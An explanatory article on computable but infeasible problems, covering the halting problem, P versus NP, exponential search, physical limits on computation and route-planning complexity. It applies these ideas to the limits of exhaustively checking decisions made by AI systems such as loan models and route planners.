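# Computable but infeasible problems and the limits of exhaustive checking of AI decisions

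## What separates a problem no computer can solve from one that would take too long?

Computability theory and computational complexity theory are the two branches of theoretical computer science that study the limits of computers. Computability theory dates from the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others worked out which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all. Complexity theory took shape in the 1960s, when digital computers had made it practical to run such procedures on a large scale, and it classifies solvable problems by the time and memory they need. A problem can be computable but infeasible, meaning that a method provably ends with the right answer but would take so long that the answer would no longer matter.

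People call both kinds of problem "impossible", but they need different responses. An auditor of an automated decision system may want to establish that no input makes it produce a forbidden output. If the system accepts only finitely many inputs, the auditor could in principle run every one. The obstacle is time, so it makes sense to look for a faster method or settle for a partial answer. When no algorithm exists for a problem, a faster computer does not help.

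### Problems, instances and algorithms

In computability theory and complexity theory, a problem is a general question with a blank in it, such as "Is n prime?" Filling the blank with 91 gives one instance of that problem. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, and it solves a problem if it stops with the correct answer on every instance. Most of the theory concerns yes-or-no questions, called decision problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* treats a decision problem as the set of instances whose answer is yes, so solving the problem means deciding whether a given instance belongs to the set.

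The difficulty comes from the requirement to handle every instance. A single yes-or-no instance always has a trivial algorithm, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. In principle, a table of answers can solve any finite collection of instances. For this reason, Mole (2025) warns in *Computational Complexity* that a few easy cases reveal very little about how hard a problem is. The theory defines hardness only for infinite families of instances.

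Proving that no algorithm can solve a problem requires a precise definition of "algorithm". Turing defined it using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Church used a quite different definition, based on a notation for functions. The two turned out to cover exactly the same functions, as did many definitions proposed later. This agreement is the main evidence for Church's thesis, the claim that these definitions capture everything a rule-governed procedure can compute. Nobody can prove this outright, because "rule-governed procedure" is an informal idea, but the thesis has held up very well.

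### The halting problem

Programs sometimes run forever, and a tool that detected this in advance would be useful. The halting problem is to determine, given the text of any program and an input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Turing's work in the 1930s established that no algorithm solves it. The proof is by contradiction and relies on running a program on its own text.

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H that solves the halting problem. Given any program P and any input x, H stops and prints "halts" or "loops", and it is always right.
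2. Use H to build a second program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it runs H on the pair (P, P), and so finds out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "loops", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H prints "halts" for the pair (D, D), then D loops. If H prints "loops", then D halts.
4. Either way H is wrong about D, although step 1 made it right about every program. So H cannot exist.

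This argument doesn't depend on speed or memory, so no future hardware will get around it. The proof only rules out a single tool that can correctly decide whether any given program halts. A programmer can still write a tool that works for many programs, since plenty of them halt or loop for obvious reasons. If a program does halt, running it for long enough will reveal that, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never halt, because it might still halt later.

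Computer scientists call a problem of this kind uncomputable or, for yes-or-no questions, undecidable. The halting problem has a great deal of company. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether the function that the program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. (The theorem comes up again in arguments about whether anyone can verify AI systems.)

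### Why a finite list always ends

The proof depends on unlimited running time. With any fixed limit, the problem becomes computable. For example, a computer can determine whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for up to a million steps.

The same reasoning applies to any question over a finite list of options. If an algorithm can write out the list, and the test on each option always ends, then testing the options one by one also ends. The search stops with a "yes" when an option passes, or with a "no" after the last one fails. This is brute-force search, and the set of options is the search space. It also works for a claim about all the options: the search stops at the first counterexample, or confirms the claim if it reaches the end without finding one.

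The halting problem for a real computer is computable because the computer's memory is finite. A machine with b bits of memory, counting every register, has 2^b possible states. If a program runs without outside input and the machine returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same sequence of states forever. So after 2^b steps, the program has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. Running it for that many steps would settle whether it halts, but this would take too long on a machine with more than a very small memory.

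Church and Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a given formal system proves it. Aaronson recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 about a more limited question, whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This question is decidable, because a computer could check all 2^n strings of n bits for one that encodes a valid proof. For n = 1000, Aaronson remarks, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search was over. Gödel wanted to know whether a cleverer method could avoid the search, and he saw no easy way to prove that none could.

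### Polynomial and exponential time

Complexity theorists make "too long" precise by expressing the number of elementary steps an algorithm takes as a function of n, the size of the instance. For each n, they count the steps for the worst instance of that size. Size means the length of the instance's description, so the size of a number is how many digits it has, not its value.

Looking for a factor of x by trying every smaller number takes about x divisions. Because input size is measured by the number of digits in x, the work grows exponentially, with each extra decimal digit multiplying it by ten. Euclid's algorithm, which determines whether two numbers have a common factor by repeatedly taking remainders, needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, as *Computational Complexity Theory* notes.

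An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its step count stays below c·n^k for some constants c and k, where n is the size of the instance. It runs in exponential time if the count grows like c^n for some c greater than 1. (Theorists often use "exponential" more loosely, to include growth such as 2^(n^2).) Doubling the size quadruples the work if the count is n^2, but if the count is 2^n, each unit added to the size doubles the work.

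In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed polynomial time as the line between feasible and infeasible problems. According to the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, as textbooks now put it, a problem is feasible exactly when it has a polynomial-time algorithm. One argument for the thesis is that the choice of machine makes little difference to which problems count as feasible. A Turing machine can simulate an ordinary computer with directly addressable memory in at most roughly the cube of the original number of steps, so a problem that takes polynomial time on one also takes polynomial time on the other. Aaronson adds that a polynomial-time algorithm remains polynomial when it calls a polynomial-time subroutine. He gives most weight to experience, arguing that polynomial algorithms have so often proved efficient in practice, and exponential ones inefficient, that theorists became comfortable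 equating polynomial time with feasibility.

Suppose that a group of people must share double rooms, and that only certain pairs get along. Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether everyone can have an acceptable room-mate, even though the number of ways to pair people off grows exponentially with the size of the group. A huge number of options therefore doesn't prove that a problem is intractable. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether there is a round trip through all n cities within a given budget. Testing every tour means checking up to n! of them. In 1962 Richard Bellman reduced the time to about n^2·2^n, which is far less but still exponential.

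The thesis has weak points that matter in practice. The definition puts no limit on k, so an algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as feasible, even though it needs 10^100 steps when n is only 10. Aaronson compares 1.00000001^n with n^10000. When n is one billion, the exponential formula gives only about 22,000 steps, while the polynomial one is already infeasible when n is 2. Both formulas are contrived, and the algorithms people use seldom resemble either. The theory's focus on the worst case is a more serious limitation. Mole gives the example of the computer game Tetris, where some questions about the best play are hard in the worst case, even to answer approximately. The proof relies on sequences of blocks designed to be hard, so it doesn't establish how well a player or a program will do on the random sequences of an ordinary game.

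Whether a problem would take too long also depends on whether one needs the exact answer. Some problems appear to take exponential time to solve exactly, but a polynomial-time algorithm can get within a guaranteed factor of the best solution. Mole words the Cobham–Edmonds thesis as the claim that no physical system has an exponential speed advantage over a Turing machine, and names quantum mechanics as the only likely source of counterexamples. A quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time using a method Peter Shor devised in the 1990s, and nobody knows how to do that on a classical computer.

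### One formula, eight assignments

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. The standard example of a problem that is probably outside P is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Questions like this arise whenever someone needs to know whether a set of requirements, such as those for a conference timetable or a circuit board, is consistent.

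Take a formula with three variables, x, y and z:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

Each bracket is a clause, and all three clauses must be true. Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments, so it is easy to check them all by brute force.

| x | y | z | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | true | true | **false** |
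| false | false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | true | true | true | false | **false** |
| true | false | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | true | true | false | true | **false** |
| true | true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | true | true | true | true | **true** |

Five assignments work, so the formula is satisfiable. With n variables the table has 2^n rows.

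Suppose a friend has done the search and wants to convince a sceptic. The friend only needs to show one row, "x false, y true, z false". The sceptic can put in those values and check the three clauses without seeing the other seven rows. Such a row is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes a "yes" quick to confirm, however long it took to find. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an imaginary machine that can guess the certificate, though people often think they stand for "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can solve the problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without a certificate.

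If the friend instead claims that no assignment works, a single row cannot establish this. In the worst case, the obvious way to convince the sceptic is to go through the entire table, and nobody knows a kind of evidence that would be short for every unsatisfiable formula. Similarly, one bad row refutes the claim that a formula is true under all assignments (for the formula above, the row where all three variables are false), but confirming the claim seems to require checking every row. Problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate form the class coNP, and the claim that no input triggers a forbidden output is a claim of this kind.

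Some problems have short certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. One example is deciding whether a number x has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than y. The certificate for a "yes" is such a divisor, and for a "no" it is the complete list of x's prime factors, all of them larger than y. To check the list, one multiplies the factors together and confirms that each is prime, using a polynomial-time test published in 2004. This version of factoring is therefore in both NP and coNP, but it has no known polynomial-time algorithm on an ordinary computer.

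### Reductions and NP-completeness

Often the only way to show that a problem is hard is to compare it with another. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone who can solve B quickly can then solve A quickly by translating it first, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into the new one, though it is easy to get this direction wrong.

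*Computational Complexity Theory* describes a reduction from formulas like the one above to the problem of whether a network of points and lines contains k points with no line between any two of them. Each clause becomes a triangle whose corners are labelled with the clause's three parts, so the formula above gives three triangles and nine points. Lines also join any two points whose labels contradict each other, such as "y" and "not y". Any three points with no lines between them must therefore come from different triangles and have labels that don't contradict each other. One such choice is "y" from the first triangle, "y" from the second and "not z" from the third. Setting y to true and z to false then satisfies the formula, whatever x is. For any number of clauses, the formula can be satisfied exactly when the network contains one point from each triangle with no lines between them, so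 a fast method for the network problem would also give a fast method for these formulas.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that SAT is NP-complete. The proof works by encoding the steps of a checking program's run as a large logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some certificate makes the program accept. Richard Karp listed 21 NP-complete problems in 1972, and later researchers have added thousands. The travelling salesman problem is among the most familiar. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

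An NP-complete problem can still have easy instances. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams says that people solve SAT "all the time in practice" and that it now serves as an engine for verification. He adds that nobody knows how to solve it significantly faster than 2^n in the worst case.

### What is proved and what is believed

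Some computable problems provably take exponential time. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, the theorem says that a sufficiently larger time limit always lets algorithms solve more problems. For inputs of length n, some problems can be solved in n^3 steps but not in n^2, and some can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument. It uses a program D that takes the text of a program P, of length n, runs P on that text for up to 2^n steps, and prints the opposite if P gives an answer in time. D always finishes, in not much more than exponential time. No polynomial-time program can produce the same answers as D, because when D is given that program's text, padded with blank lines if necessary to allow enough steps, it prints the opposite of the program's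 answer on the same text.

D is artificial, but some natural problems are just as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess on an n × n board, where the problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. Every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to this one, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. If the rules instead limit the length of a game to a polynomial in n, the problem needs only a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody has proved that any problem of that kind takes more than polynomial time. The theorem does not apply to ordinary chess, which is a single finite game on 64 squares rather than an infinite family of games.

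No comparable proof exists for NP-complete problems. They are intractable only if P ≠ NP, which is a conjecture. P is contained in NP, NP in the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and that class in exponential time. P and exponential time are provably different, so at least one of these classes must be strictly smaller than the next, but nobody has proved which. Whether NP and coNP differ is also an open question, though most theorists expect that they do.

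The case for P ≠ NP is partly intuitive. Aaronson suggests that if the classes were equal, it would be as though anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. He reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P ≠ NP. The better evidence is that people have searched for decades without finding a fast algorithm for any of the many NP-complete problems, even though a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them. This is good inductive evidence, but not a proof. The room-sharing problem also seemed to require brute force until Edmonds found a fast algorithm for it.

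P ≠ NP would mean that NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time, but not necessarily exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999, is the stronger conjecture that the worst-case time for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three parts to each clause, grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step, and that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are leading an outside review. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu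 exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. As of 7 November the experts had not given their verdict, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

If the proof survives, NP-complete problems will remain intractable in the sense that they have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and the results that rest on the time hierarchy theorem will stand. The proof may not speed up anything either. Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day, and *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. If that figure is right, the algorithm is an extreme case of the gap between growth rate and practical speed that critics of the Cobham–Edmonds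 thesis point to.

On 23 November both companies published proofs that two other classes, VP and VNP, are different. These are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations with additions and multiplications, and the conjecture that they differ dates from 1979. The proofs again passed checks in Lean, but Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, that no human mathematician had checked its proof. The result does not settle P versus NP, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed as unsolved on 28 November. Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks the new results may bring a solution closer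 but that it will probably take new approaches, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

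## How quickly does trying every option become impossible?

Suppose a bank's model reads a form with n yes-or-no fields and sets the interest rate on a loan. An auditor wants to establish that the rate never exceeds the legal maximum. Each extra field doubles the number of possible forms, so there are 2^n of them. The auditor tries them all at a billion forms a second, which is optimistic for anything but a small model.

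| Fields | Possible applicants | Time at a billion tests a second | Time on a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^13 years | about 40 million years |

At a billion tests a second, checking every combination of 100 fields would take nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Checking a model that complies with the law would take all of that time, because the search ends early only if it finds an illegal rate.

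Doubling the computer's speed lets it handle one more yes-or-no field in the same time. A million is about 2^20, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more of these fields. One realistic question, such as annual income in whole dollars up to a million, would cancel that gain because it has about as many possible answers as 20 yes-or-no fields have combinations.

Some combinations are impossible, since nobody is both under 18 and over 65, and the auditor can skip those. But to reduce a 100-field form to as few combinations as a 40-field one, the auditor would have to rule out all but one in 10^18.

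### Testing every number

Programmers do test every input when there are few enough. Computers often store a number in 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) compared 13 software libraries with a high-precision reference. They tried every value for functions of one 32-bit number, such as the sine, so they know that no input gives a larger error than the worst one they found.

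A function of two 32-bit numbers, such as x to the power y, has up to 2^64 pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Gladman and colleagues call an exhaustive search impossible with academic resources. They used a program that samples inputs and then concentrates on the regions where the errors look largest. The worst error it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, because an untested pair could give a larger one.

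Even an exhaustive test covers only the conditions that the tester chose. AMD's hyperbolic tangent function is correct for every 32-bit input when the computer rounds to the nearest number, but Gladman and colleagues report a wrong answer for an input near 9.01 when it rounds towards zero. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) describes a test of all 4 billion inputs under each of the four common rounding modes in the standard for computer arithmetic. It also reports that two existing libraries get the sine wrong for more than 200 million inputs in a 31-bit format. Those libraries round to their own format first, and rounding again to 31 bits can give a different result from rounding once.

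In *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann took exhaustive search much further. They looked for 64-bit numbers whose exact sine, cosine or tangent lies so close to a rounding boundary that a library needs extra precision to round it correctly. For the sine, they covered 1,014 blocks of 2^52 numbers, about 4.6 × 10^18 in all. That is about as many as the possible applicants on a loan form with 62 fields. The search takes less than two weeks on up to 16 machines with 512 cores each.

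A direct high-precision check takes around 10,000 processor cycles per input, so using it on every input would have taken decades instead of weeks. Lefèvre and colleagues instead arranged the inputs in sequences in which the sine changes only slightly from one input to the next. A cubic polynomial approximates the sine over each sequence, so the program can move from one input to the next with three additions and a comparison. It runs the high-precision check only on inputs that this quick test flags, and the authors proved that the test cannot miss a hard case.

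This shortcut depends on knowing the mathematics of the sine function. An auditor who can only submit forms to the bank's model has no such formula. The shortcut also doesn't help much with larger inputs. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

Language models have far more possible inputs. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Nearly all are gibberish, but a claim about every prompt covers those too. Even if only 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would be 10^40 prompts, which would take about 3 × 10^23 years to test.

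### A physical ceiling

The mathematician and biophysicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no system can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. This limit would apply to any computer.

Bremermann's argument combines two results from physics. A machine has to represent information physically, for instance as energy levels, and Einstein's equation E = mc^2 limits the energy available to a machine of mass m. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that distinguishing two energy levels that differ by ΔE takes at least about h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. Together these allow at most mc^2/h bits per second, which is under 2 × 10^47 for one gram. Bremermann then calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10^27 grams, could have processed no more than about 10^93 bits if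 it had been running for as long as the Earth has existed.

If testing one completed form takes at least one bit of processing, even this computer could not test every way of filling in a loan form with 309 yes-or-no fields, because there are 2^309 ways, slightly more than 10^93. For the same reason, nobody could verify an electronic circuit with 309 on-off inputs by trying every combination. The number of possible 20-token prompts is ten million times the limit.

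The estimate counts the power supply as part of the machine's mass and assumes that all of it goes into representing information. Bremermann considered this generous, since a real machine also needs measuring apparatus and some redundancy to correct errors. He still called his limit a conjecture and acknowledged that the argument did not cover every complication. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 1999) later treated speed and memory separately. Energy limits the speed, and the number of independent ways the system can vary limits the memory.

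The threshold of 309 fields is only a rough guide. Bremermann's own example of an impossible search had 300 yes-or-no variables, but 2^300 is about 500 times smaller than 10^93. The search would still exceed 10^93 bits if each test needed more than about 500 bits of processing, and just reading the answers takes 300. The choice of the Earth also makes little difference. According to *Transcomputational Problems* (2015), a post on the theory blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, adding less than 30 to the exponent is enough to go beyond the scale of the known universe. A factor of 10^30 adds only about 100 fields.

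Bremermann's limit rules out brute force on these problems, but other methods may still work. *Transcomputational Problems* gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, which no longer requires trying every divisor. It also retells an anecdote from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak about his first program, which was meant to find a route for a knight that visits every square of a chessboard by trying every move at each step. Before running it, Wozniak worked out that it would take about 10^25 years.

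Some problems remain infeasible even with a better method than trying every option. The same post describes a theorem by Larry Stockmeyer about logical formulas of a certain kind that fit into 640 characters. Any circuit that can decide all of them must have more gates than the observable universe has atoms. This is a worst-case result, so a small program might still be able to decide every formula people actually come up with.

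### What quantum search would change

Quantum computers can search faster than ordinary ones by using an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996, which finds one item among N in roughly √N steps. For the loan form, N is 2^n, so the search takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. At a billion steps a second, a quantum computer would search a 60-field form in about a second and a 100-field form in about ten days. A 200-field form would take about 3 × 10^13 years, and the 20-token prompts would take more than 10^33 years.

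The computer starts by putting all N forms into a superposition, in which each form has an amplitude. The square of the amplitude is the probability that a measurement will produce that form. At first all the amplitudes are equal, so measuring immediately would almost certainly give the wrong form, as the tutorial *Grover's Algorithm* points out. The algorithm has to raise the amplitude of the correct form before measuring.

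Suppose a form has two fields, and the model gives an illegal rate for one of the four possible ways to fill it in. Each of the four completed forms starts with an amplitude of 1/2. The algorithm runs the model on the superposition and flips the sign of the amplitude for the form with the illegal rate, so the average of the four amplitudes falls to 1/4. It then reflects every amplitude about this average, which turns −1/2 into 1 and each 1/2 into 0. A measurement is now certain to produce the form with the illegal rate.

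With more forms, each early step raises the amplitude by only about 2/√N, so the number of steps grows with √N. The *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information* gives this number as about π√N/4, compared with N/2 tests for an even chance of success on an ordinary computer.

No quantum algorithm can do much better if it can learn about the model only by running it. Grover's paper, *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, explains that an algorithm running for T steps can be sensitive to the model's output on at most about T^2 forms. If there are many more forms than that, the output on at least one could change from legal to illegal without the algorithm detecting it, so T must be at least roughly √N. Shor's factoring method does far better because it uses the mathematical structure of the problem.

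### Finding the best route without trying them all

Ordinary computers can also use structure to get an exact answer without testing every option. Consider a travelling salesman problem in which a delivery van needs the shortest round trip through 20 stops. The starting point doesn't matter, so there are 19! possible orders for the other stops. If distances are the same in both directions, each route is as long as its reverse, which leaves 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, routes to test. Testing a billion a second would take almost two years.

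The Held–Karp algorithm, which Michael Held and Richard Karp developed in the early 1960s independently of Bellman's closely related work, avoids most of this checking. Suppose two partial routes start at the same place, visit the same ten stops in different orders and end at the same stop. The van has the same stops left to visit either way, so the longer partial route can never be part of the shortest round trip. With the last stop fixed, the other nine can be visited in 9! = 362,880 orders, and the algorithm needs to keep only the shortest.

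Let D(S, j) be the length of the shortest path that starts at stop 1, visits every stop in the set S once and ends at stop j, which is in S. If c(i, j) is the distance from i to j, then for any set of two or more stops:

D(S, j) = the smallest value of D(S without j, i) + c(i, j), over all stops i in S other than j.

The algorithm fills in a table of these values, from the smallest sets to the largest, and finally adds the distance back to stop 1. The table has on the order of n·2^n entries, and each takes at most n comparisons, so the running time is about n^2·2^n, as MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* explains. For 20 stops, this is about 4 × 10^8 steps, which would take under half a second at a billion steps a second.

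Because the growth is still exponential, 30 stops would take about 16 minutes, 40 about 20 days and 60 about 130,000 years. Memory can run out even sooner, since the table for 40 stops has about 4 × 10^13 entries. *Dynamic programming treatment of the travelling salesman problem* (Bellman, 1962) described the method as workable for up to 17 cities, and *A dynamic programming approach to sequencing problems* (Held and Karp, 1961) said that using it directly was not practical for large problems. If a computer can handle at most 17 cities, one a million times faster could handle 34. Methods with no guaranteed time limit can be faster in practice, according to UC Irvine's lecture notes *Exact TSP algorithm*, which call the gap between theory and practice a big open problem.

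The auditor may not need to check every applicant if the loan model is a simple scorecard, which starts from a base rate and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each answer. The auditor can find the highest possible rate by choosing whichever answer to each question gives the higher rate. With 100 fields this takes 100 comparisons, and if the resulting rate is legal, so is every other applicant's. This method no longer works if the effect of one answer depends on the others, as it usually does in a neural network. Verification programs for neural networks are designed to rule out whole groups of inputs at once, but they can also take exponential time in the worst case.

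## Which claims about a decision can only be settled by ruling out every alternative?

Suppose an AI system has planned a delivery van's round trip through 20 stops, and a manager wants to check four claims about the route.

1. It visits every stop.
2. It is shorter than 500 km.
3. No other route through the same stops is shorter.
4. It stays under 500 km whichever roads close.

The manager can settle the first two claims by ticking off 20 stops and adding up 20 distances. The third claim is about every other possible route, of which there are about 6 × 10^16. The fourth is about every combination of closed roads.

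Before anyone can check the fourth claim, the company has to specify how many roads may close at once and how the van responds. Suppose the van keeps the planned order of stops and takes the shortest open route from each stop to the next. A computer can then quickly calculate the trip's length for any one set of closures. In a district with 1,000 roads, five roads can close in about 8 × 10^12 ways, which would take over two hours to test at a billion per second. Ten roads can close in 2.6 × 10^23 ways, which would take about eight million years to test at the same rate.

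In theory, ten closures is still an easy case, because the number of combinations grows only as the tenth power of the number of roads. The problem becomes NP-hard when the number of closures is part of the input. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that this is true even for a drive from one place to another with no stops.

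### Why one counterexample is enough

The third and fourth claims are universal, meaning they hold only if nothing in a large set contradicts them. One shorter route refutes the third claim, and one bad set of closures refutes the fourth. A manager who finds either can convince the company in minutes, however long the search took. But trying a billion routes without finding a shorter one doesn't confirm that none exists.

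Unlike a claim about every option, a claim that some option exists can be confirmed by one example. Finding one route under 450 km confirms that such a route exists, but refuting the claim means ruling out every route.

| Claim | Short evidence that it is true | Short evidence that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The route visits every stop | The route | The route |
| The route is under 500 km | The route and the distances | The route and the distances |
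| Some route is under 450 km | One such route | Unknown in general |
| No route is shorter than this one | Unknown in general | One shorter route |
| This route stays under 500 km whichever k roads close | Unknown in general | One set of closures |
| The shortest route is exactly 480 km | Unknown in general | Unknown in general |

If NP equals coNP, every true claim that no route is shorter than a given one has a short proof. If the two classes differ, some true claims of this kind have no short proof, although many still do.

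De Biasi (2014), in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, shows that in the worst case, having the system's route makes the claim no easier to settle than when planning from scratch. The proof starts with a logical formula made of clauses and adds a spare variable, w, to every clause. Setting w to true then satisfies the whole formula, whatever values the other variables take. A standard translation turns the formula into a set of stops with links between them, so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to a round trip along the links.

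One link, which a trip uses only if w is true, has length 2. The other links have length 1, and stops without a link between them are 3 apart. With n stops, the trip that corresponds to setting w to true has length n + 1 and is easy to find. A shorter trip would have to avoid the long link, so it would correspond to an assignment that satisfies the formula with w false. Such an assignment also satisfies the original formula. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the easy trip is the shortest could therefore solve SAT quickly.

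Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, had already proved this result by a different method. They also showed that, in general, it is just as hard to establish that a route is at most 10% longer than the best one, or at most ten times as long. In their proof, stops without a link are so far apart that a route going directly between even one such pair is far longer than a route that uses only links.

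This second result relies on distances that don't occur on real roads, where the shortest drive between two stops is never longer than a drive that goes through a third. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz note that when this condition holds and distances are the same in both directions, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. The manager can run that algorithm as a check. If its route is shorter than the AI system's, the system's route is not the shortest. Otherwise, the system's route is also at most 50% longer than the shortest.

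Some claims about the best option are easy to check exactly. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz give an example from job scheduling, shown here with small numbers. A workshop has ten hours left and can do either one ten-hour job or any ten of twenty one-hour jobs. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten short jobs. To show that the long job pays best, the workshop need only add up the ten best-paid short jobs and compare the total with the long job's pay. Ruling out every alternative therefore requires an argument that covers them all, but not always a separate check of each one.

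A claim can also combine the two forms. "The shortest route is exactly 480 km" means that some route is that long and no route is shorter. De Biasi notes that checking such a claim is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition.

Suppose residents complain about the van passing a school, and the company replies that this was the only shortest route. Someone who could get instant answers to NP questions could easily check the reply. If all routes are under 1,000 km and measured in whole metres, about 20 questions of the form "Is there a route no longer than this?" would determine the shortest length, because each answer halves the range of possible lengths. One more question would settle whether two different routes have that length. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in OT*, a linguistics paper that uses routes as a comparison, reports that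 deciding whether the best route is unique is complete for the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with instant answers to NP questions.

### When "there is" and "for all" alternate

Suppose the dispatcher can choose a new route after the roads close. The fourth claim then becomes that for every set of k closures, there is a route under 500 km. A set of closures no longer refutes the claim by itself, because you must also show that every remaining route is at least 500 km long, which is another universal claim. In general, there is now no short evidence either for or against the claim.

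This claim belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer introduced in 1972. The first level consists of NP ("there is") and coNP ("for all"), and each further level allows one more switch between the two. A typical second-level question is whether there is some x such that, for all y, an easily checked condition holds. In the delivery example, x is a set of closures, y is a route, and the question is whether some set of closures leaves every open route at 500 km or longer. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (Grüne and Wulf, 2023) proved that this question is complete for the second level if each closure blocks a direct link between two stops, so every other problem of the same form reduces to it.

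The third level adds a move before the closures. The company pays to keep some roads clear, a storm closes some of the others, and the dispatcher then chooses a route. The question is whether the company can choose which roads to keep clear so that a route under 500 km remains after any set of closures the storm could cause. Grüne and colleagues proved that this question is complete for the third level and that each additional move raises the level by one. They proved the same for 25 other classic problems, including packing a knapsack and scheduling jobs.

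If the number of moves is part of the input, these problems are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Playing through every sequence of moves may take exponential time, but the computer only has to store the sequence it is currently exploring.

Drivers face a similar problem when they learn of each closure only when they reach it. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced this problem as the Canadian Traveller Problem in 1991. According to *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024), planning for the worst possible closures is PSPACE-complete when the number of closures can vary, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number.

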